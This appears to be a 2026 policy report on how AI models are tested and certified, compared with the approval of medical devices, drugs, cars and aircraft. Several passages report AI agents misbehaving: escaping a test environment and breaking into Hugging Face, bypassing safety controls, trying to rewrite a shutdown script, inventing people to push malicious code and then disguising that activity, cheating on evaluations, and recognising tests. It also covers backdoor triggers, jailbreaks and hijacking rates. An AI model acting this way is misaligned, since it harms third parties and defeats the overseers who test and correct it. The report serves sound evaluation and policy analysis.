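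According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later review of such attacks, Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is impressive, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The largest model in the test had 14 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as GLM-5.2. The scanner also works less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code, than when it always produces the same sentence.

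Not every poisoned model memorises its poisoned training data, either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had poisoned. Their method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The trusted model never learns the hidden behaviour, so prompts close to the trigger stand out. One of their poisoned models quoted Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter, and prompts that only touched on Harry Potter also stood out slightly. An auditor could therefore get a hint of the hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger. However, the method needs a clean model for comparison, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of test prompts close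 to the triggers.

Hughes and colleagues tested a situation closer to a hospital's, where the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour it fears but not what triggers it. They made about 800 poisoned models with up to 70 billion weights. For the models with a trigger word, they added each of about 24,000 candidate words to about 150 prompts and counted how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

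The researchers had put the trigger on the list, though, and a real tester would have to be lucky to include it. The same list would give 576 million two-word phrases to test. On some models, so many random words produced the bad behaviour that testers could not have picked out the real trigger. One type of attack had no trigger word and made the model negative whenever the conversation was about Elon Musk. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every planted behaviour.

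Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases without running the model, but only on two very small models. For now, a scan that finds a trigger is a strong reason to refuse a model, while a clean scan is only modest reassurance. A deployer of GLM-5.2 can run these scans itself, but only the developer or a certifier with access to the weights can run them on a closed model.

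A deployer can sometimes catch a triggered behaviour when it happens, without knowing the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that reacts to the date. In its training examples, conversations dated 2026 ended with an extra command that secretly sent data to an outsider. A certifier that tested the agent in 2025 under the true date would have seen nothing wrong. A bank using the agent could stop the theft by checking every command before it runs, if the check recognises a disguised command.

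### Forecasting rare failures

For mistakes too rare to appear in a trial of 300 letters, the hospital could use the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. They take the probability p that a test query produces a particular bad answer and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

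Suppose the worst of 100 letters has a 0.1% chance of omitting an allergy, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance (both numbers are invented). Extending the line gives a 4.6% chance for the worst of 10,000 letters and 13% for the worst of 100,000. The hospital would reach 100,000 letters in five years.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Across all the sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which could lead a hospital to accept a dangerous model.

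The method needs realistic test queries, which favours a deployer with its own past cases. The forecasts also require good estimates of p. A deployer with the weights can calculate the probability of a specific wording directly, but an omission can take many forms, so the hospital would have to generate each letter repeatedly. To measure a 0.1% chance for 1,000 letters, it might generate each one 3,000 times. At GLM-5.2's price of $4.40 per million tokens, 3 million letters of 1,000 tokens would cost about $13,000, and another program would have to check them for omissions.

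Developers can also look for rare failures in their own daily use of a model. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model bypassed safety controls to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, for example by overstating what the user had authorised. At that rate, a trial of 300 tasks would have at most a 3% chance of showing even one case. A certifier could check the figure against the developer's records, but a bank deploying the model has to take it on trust.

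### When the model recognises the test

Even a long test can mislead if the model recognises it. One way to measure this evaluation awareness is to count how often the model's output mentions being tested. According to the news site Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower figure might mean only that the awareness had become harder to see. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized".

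Other evidence supports Apollo's caution. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built simple detectors that read the internal activity of six open-weight models. For every model, the best detector could tell test questions from real conversations with an area under the curve above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had noticed a test. The detectors may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and ordinary chat.

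It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which making the same changes to open-weight models' reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers.

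Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's behaviour because the model so often said it was being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), a forum post, argues that GPT-6 Astra probably recognised an important test, since it reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the cases. OpenAI distinguishes such reasoning from acting on it in a way that undermines the result, and that distinction seems right. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, so reading that reasoning is becoming a weaker check.

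Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for a certifier with a standard test than for a hospital watching live work. A certifier reuses the same kind of scenario, which is often artificial and makes misbehaviour suspiciously easy, and descriptions of it can end up in the next model's training data. The hospital's letters concern real patients, so there is no test to recognise. However, a model could still behave better when it suspects monitoring, and the hospital learns of a failure only after the model has written a bad letter, which a doctor must then catch.

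Certifiers can make their tests more realistic by using recorded tasks, which contain clutter from real work that is hard to invent. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks recorded from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It still lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its results. A certifier would also have to get such records from developers or deployers. The hospital already has its old discharge notes, and could run GLM-5.2 on them without sending them to anyone.

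### What changes after the certificate

A certifier tests a model before most deployers have decided how to use it. Each deployer then adds its own instructions, which can change how safely the model behaves. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds on its own website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, but a bank that connects the model to its own product writes its own instructions and can't assume the same result. Anthropic also found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to lie than Anthropic's other recent models did. A shop's sales instructions could therefore lead the model to lie in ways that a certifier's standard test would not show.

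The deployer also decides which tools an agent can use. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. If that rate held outside the tests, an attacker who sent 1,000 such messages could still expect about two to succeed. The harm they could do depends on whether the agent can only read email or can also make payments, so CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* recommends measuring attacks separately by what they would do. Only the bank knows which of those actions its agent could take.

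Further training can introduce a danger that was absent when the certifier tested the model. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get the data for such training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, models with a planted trigger had average scores on four general tests within about 2.5% of those of clean models. A hospital comparing a supplier's medical version of GLM-5.2 with the original might see nothing wrong in such scores. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%, but seeing that shift requires a similarly trained clean model for comparison, which the hospital probably wouldn't have.

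The developer of a closed model can replace it with another version under the same name. OpenAI warns in its report on Astra that the comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. OpenAI also corrected Astra's own scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review a model again after major changes and run continuous automatic checks on its behaviour over the internet. Such checks could detect a change that affects every customer, but not that one hospital had rewritten its instructions or started feeding the model notes from a new ward.

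## What have official evaluators and users actually caught in AI models?

Official evaluators have found serious weaknesses in several AI models, but their published findings have rarely led anyone to withdraw or change one. The US government action that took a leading model off the market in June 2026 was a response to a report by Amazon's researchers. When AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face a month later, Hugging Face noticed before the developer of the agents' models did.

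### The assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, so anyone could have downloaded the model in the three weeks before it. CAISI itself downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, measures how close a model gets to a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

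Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote itself. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide. Few buyers have such a test, so few could have caught the exaggeration. Z.ai reported no results of its own for hacking, hijacking or safeguards.

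CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking in a simulated office, hiding malicious instructions in the email, calendar and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks, though only against one task. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The safeguards did less well. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to build working attacks step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

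CAISI warns that the model may behave differently when a buyer rents it from Z.ai or another hosting company, especially on security and safeguards tests. CAISI also left the model's refusal training in place, so a determined attacker could get at least as much help as its results show. It did not test for hidden triggers.

The hijacking result is most useful to the hospital, because its model would read referral letters from outside. A clean result against 31 known attacks is encouraging, but attackers can write new ones.

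### DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

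Those figures would have helped a bank choosing a model in January 2025, but by the time CAISI published them, downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since that month.

The politics around the report gave readers some reason to be suspicious. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But CAISI also reports findings that favour Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's good hijacking result. Testers outside government have found similar weaknesses. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, got past the safeguards of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts, partly by using a jailbreak already published for its predecessor.

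CAISI does not run the same tests on every model. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covered capabilities and censorship. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The evaluation included no results for hijacking or jailbreaks, so it is of little help to a bank that wants to know whether an email could hijack its agent.

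Evaluators assessed Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, much earlier in its life. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. (UK AISI, or simply AISI, is the British government's AI Security Institute.) In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting it.

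The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, once someone had told it to and given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so many real networks would be harder to attack. But the institutes also capped how much text K3 could process in each attempt, and AISI has found that raising such caps changes how capable a model appears to be. The institutes published these findings in time to influence the release of the weights but made no recommendation about the release.

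### Findings across many models

AISI tested more than 30 leading models between November 2023 and December 2025. Until then it had mostly shared its results with government and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Any fault a company fixed after a private warning is therefore missing from the public record.

According to the UK government's summary of the published findings, every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies. But MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the testers needed 40 times longer to break in than two years earlier. AISI works with the companies on their safeguards and may have contributed to this improvement. The companies were also improving their defences for their own reasons, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

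In July 2026 AISI added that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend may get a score that overstates its skill, so the rankings of hacking ability also call for some caution.

Both institutes also worked with several AI companies on the results of a public contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

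The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. A bank with time for only a few hijacking tests should therefore prefer attacks that have already worked on a highly resistant model.

### Did anyone stop or change a model?

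Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. As with the later 5.1 versions, only Fable had the extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break those safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

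Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user.

This looks like a false alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "not cutting-edge". Officials seem to have worried more about future jailbreaks, because Amazon's report convinced them that more dangerous ones were close.

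Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after users had been without it for 19 days, with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards with and without the filter and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the officials who ordered the restriction. The restriction and the new filter probably made no one much safer, and the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

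Anthropic could make that change in weeks because Fable runs only on machines that it or its partners control. Z.ai can't do the same for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded, so a warning about an open-weight model mostly helps people who haven't chosen a model yet.

In late November 2026 the evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to a hospital running a downloaded copy, because the filters on DeepSeek's own servers do not come with the weights. About a week after the finding, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. The test may be part of the reason for the policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes the timing,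 but DeepSeek had probably begun work on the 12-page document before Concordia's result came out.

There is little sign that American companies turned away from Chinese models after CAISI's warnings. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee found that these models were widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Companies that chose other models after reading CAISI's report would also be hard to identify.

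### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off when several agents escaped the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a more capable prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

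OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood how much the agents were cooperating.

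Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It had worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

An unrelated alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate a test run, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

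OpenAI had far more information than Hugging Face, including records of the agents' messages and two earlier alerts, but its staff treated each sign as a local problem. Hugging Face had intruders in its own systems, which gave it a strong reason to find out who they were. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, outsiders would probably never have heard about the warnings in May and June.

A trial by Hugging Face would not have prevented the break-in, because Hugging Face was not using the models. A certifier that tested only models headed for release might also have missed the prototype. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, so a dangerous model was caught and shut down, but only after it had done harm.

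The breach is weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells, because OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

### Accidents during official tests

AISI had a similar accident in the same month, while testing seven models on simulated networks with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and has found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The tasks were hard and AISI had set some of them up incorrectly, so these rates don't predict how either model behaves in an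 office.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A maintainer from outside AISI refused while the test was still running, and the agent reacted by making its earlier activity look harmless. AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when their monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped the tests within about an hour.

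AISI calls this the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, which is generous, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill and general network monitoring raised the alarm. But AISI published the result a week later, with an account of its own mistakes, and has since started testing for the behaviour. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

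OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This and AISI's finding could both be right, because OpenAI relied partly on recordings of its staff's everyday coding, while AISI's simulations presumably gave the model more opportunities to attack something. A bank that read only OpenAI's account would have been too confident in Astra.

Private testers have had accidents as well. On 29 July Irregular, the firm that also tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills, told OpenAI that one of its test set-ups had mistakenly been connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says a model had broken into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case the week before. Unlike reading discharge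 letters, thorough testing of an AI agent's hacking skills can therefore put strangers at risk.

### Who raised the alarm?

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Kind of danger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, September 2025 | CAISI | Hijacking; help for attackers | No known change |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026 | Struppek and colleagues | Help for attackers | No known change |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's researchers | Help for attackers | 19 days offline, then a stricter filter |
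| OpenAI's test models, July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | The model's own actions | OpenAI shut down the prototype |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests, July 2026 | A software maintainer, then AISI's security staff | The model's own actions | AISI stopped the tests and began tightening controls |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests, July 2026 | Irregular | The model's own actions | Irregular paused the tests |
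| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | The model's own actions, in simulation | No known change |
| A DeepSeek model, November 2026 | Concordia AI | The model's own actions | New release policy, perhaps unrelated |

Eight cases are far too few to give a rate, and the table includes only cases that somebody chose to publish. Even so, it is striking that none was first reported by an ordinary customer whose model had failed in use. The table also includes no cases of planted behaviour or of a model that was simply unsuited to its setting.

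Ordinary customers find models that fit their work badly, as they did with the sepsis alarm and in the Medicare pilot, but AI developers seldom announce these findings publicly. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw heavily on news reports, so they too will tend to include dramatic failures more often than less striking ones, such as a dosage missing from a letter.

The lack of reports of planted behaviour is harder to interpret. Such behaviour may be rare in widely used models, or nobody may have found it yet. A hidden trigger that worked as its author intended would produce no report.

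The record also undercounts successes, because a prevented harm leaves no incident to report. If AISI privately persuades a company to fix a safeguard before launch, or a doctor corrects a wrong dose before a letter goes out, the public never learns that the model was dangerous. This makes both evaluators and deployers look less useful than they are, and there is no way to tell which group is underrated more.

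Failures that nobody noticed, by contrast, make both look better. AISI's agents acted against real people for three days before its staff knew, and an agent that sent its data out by a less conspicuous route might have continued for longer. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

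## What does the record of product safety approval show?

Regulators have approved medical devices, medicines, cars and aircraft for decades, so researchers have had time to count some of the dangers that regulators missed. Researchers can also compare approval systems, because similar products have often faced a strict check in one country and a looser one in another.

### Medical devices

A company needs separate approvals to sell a new heart valve in the United States and Europe. In the US it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency that usually requires a clinical trial for a device this risky. In Europe it hires a notified body, a type of organisation that will also certify some medical AI under the EU's AI Act. Before the EU tightened its device rules in 2021, notified bodies checked whether a device was safe and worked as its maker intended, but seldom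 whether patients benefited from it.

In a 2016 study in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues followed 309 new devices for the heart, skeleton and nervous system that were approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 approved in Europe first, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 approved in the US first. After adjusting for differences between the devices, they estimated that those approved in Europe first were 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall at any given time, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

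Some of this gap may come from the makers' choices, since a company with a questionable device has good reason to apply first where approval is easier. But that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

The stricter system also kept devices from patients. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 newly approved European heart and blood-vessel devices and found that US approval lagged European approval by three to seven years. Only seven of the 27 had US approval. Some of the other 20 may have been bad devices, and some makers may never have applied, so it is unknown how many good devices American patients went without.

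Hwang's figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. If an American-style review had cut the alert rate of the Europe-first devices from 27% to 14%, it would have avoided about 29 alerts and delayed 170 devices that never had one, or about six such devices for each alert avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the typical alert concerned a reworded instruction leaflet or a failing valve.

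One of Hwang's co-authors told TCTMD, for *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that clinicians in Europe seem to wait for American trial results before recommending a device. They did not rely on their own system alone, but also used the stricter approver's evidence without being bound by its decision, much as a hospital can with CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

There was little European evidence to use. Wild and her colleagues could not see what the notified bodies had reviewed, because it was not public, so they worked from Austrian hospital-funding assessments. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review, describes how Heneghan and colleagues investigated devices that British authorities had warned about. They asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for the approving body's name, the clinical data and details of the fault. Four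 makers supplied the data. A hospital asking the same questions would probably have done no better.

The American record looks less favorable on closer study. Many medical devices in the United States can avoid a full review if they resemble one already on sale, and the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) found that studies disagree about whether these devices or the fully reviewed ones have more recalls. The fully reviewed ones are generally riskier, which may hide the benefit of the review. Recalls also undercount failures, because doctors in several specialties said that reporting a device's problems was futile, impossible or unnecessary.

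### Medicines

New medicines face some of the most demanding tests of any product, yet much about their safety is still unknown when they are approved. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. A new safety problem emerged for 32% of them. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label), 59 public safety messages and three withdrawals, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017).

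The FDA's miss rate depends on what counts as a miss. Of the 222 drugs it approved, three (1.4%) should not have been on sale, as far as anyone has discovered, but about a third had at least one serious risk that nobody knew about at approval. Most of that third stayed on the market because doctors could manage the risk once they knew about it. A pass/fail certificate for an AI model would not give a buyer that kind of detail.

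Approval trials are too small and too short to find every harm. Most trials that decide an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. By the rule of three, if a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases of liver failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million. A six-month trial also can't detect harm that takes a year to appear.

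Faster review does not necessarily lead to more safety problems. Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events of drugs reviewed more slowly, perhaps because the quick reviews were the easy cases. Drugs approved just before the regulator's deadline had more events than others, which suggests that deadlines can lead regulators to approve doubtful cases. Events were also more common among drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a promising treatment reach patients on early signs of benefit while trials continue.

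Cancer drugs often take that route. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020, and the FDA took a safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. That figure includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label, so it isn't directly comparable to Downing's 32%. Boxed warnings, public messages and withdrawals together affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, though the follow-up was probably shorter than Downing's. The first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval, even though regulators knew at approval that they still had much to learn about these drugs.

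### Cars and the diesel test

In the US, the maker of a new car certifies that it meets federal standards, and no official has to approve its crash safety before it goes on sale. The government's road safety agency buys some cars to test and can order a recall. European countries require a national authority's approval before a car goes on sale.

Comparing cars built to European and American rules should be a good test of prior approval, but the crash data can't settle the question. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) estimated the risk of injury for cars built to each region's rules, then applied each estimate to the other region's crashes to reduce the effect of differences in roads and driving. Cars built to European rules protected people better in front and side crashes, while cars built to American rules did better in rollovers.

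The rollover result shows how uncertain these findings are. In a 2018 journal version, Flannagan and colleagues estimated that someone in a typical European rollover would have a 6.7% risk of serious injury or death in an American car and 10.3% in a European one. The gap is 3.6 percentage points, but the two estimates have standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.0 points, so the uncertainty in the gap is about 4.7 points. SAFER, a Swedish research centre that took part, warned that some differences might come from the data or the populations rather than the regulations.

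Even a precise result would not isolate the effect of prior approval, because the two regions also have different technical standards. A European car could be safer in a side crash because the European test is tougher, rather than because regulators approve cars before sale. The comparison does not show that cars are much more dangerous where makers certify themselves. But American makers certify against fixed published standards and face recalls if they are wrong.

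For emissions, by contrast, US regulators must certify a car before it is sold. For model years 2009 to 2015, they certified Volkswagen diesels whose software recognised the official test. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a laboratory test, it turned the pollution controls fully on, and on the road it turned them down.

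A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group that hoped to show that diesel cars sold in the United States were clean. The researchers drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

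The team published its results in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed them on technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested them again and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015, after US regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

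Neither certifiers nor customers would have caught this by carrying on as usual. The certifier ran the same test every time, which left it open to the same weakness that evaluation awareness creates in AI testing. Owners had no reason to look, because the cars drove well and the pollution harmed other people. Getting an answer took an outsider who ran a different test and a regulator that could withhold approval.

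### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both the certifier and the users misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The reason for this arrangement is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. But Boeing also paid them, and in a 2016 company survey that a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

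One system they had to check was software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In an early safety document, Boeing told the FAA that the software could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the figure to 2.5 degrees, but many of the FAA's engineers did not know. The FAA also let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Regulators in other countries largely accepted the FAA's work, so they missed the same problems.

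On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut the power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The captain's report left out the most important details. Mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly, and the next morning it crashed with 189 people aboard. The pilots, as users of the aircraft, had experienced the danger, but the people who needed to know about it were not told enough.

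The FAA then reminded pilots how to stop the tail from moving by itself. In December 2018, its engineers estimated that without a change to the software, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of about 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA decided that the reminder was enough while Boeing rewrote the software, and the estimate became public only at a congressional hearing a year later. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, although pilots at American Airlines had pressed Boeing about the software in November. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

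China grounded the 737 MAX the day after its second fatal crash, and Europe did so a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March, then kept the aircraft out of the air for 20 months. It could enforce the grounding because every aircraft has a registration number and an owner who must obey the FAA's orders, which is not true of copies of GLM-5.2.

After the first crash, the central body had better information than any airline and the power to act, but it still let the aircraft fly. An airline that had seen the estimate of 15 crashes might well have decided differently.

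### Who pays the auditor?

A maker that pays for its own check has an interest in the result, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

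Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. A random half kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'.

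Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements in both groups:

| Share of pollution readings | Factory chooses and pays the auditor | Random auditor, central fund, repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit, according to the auditor | 16% | 33% |
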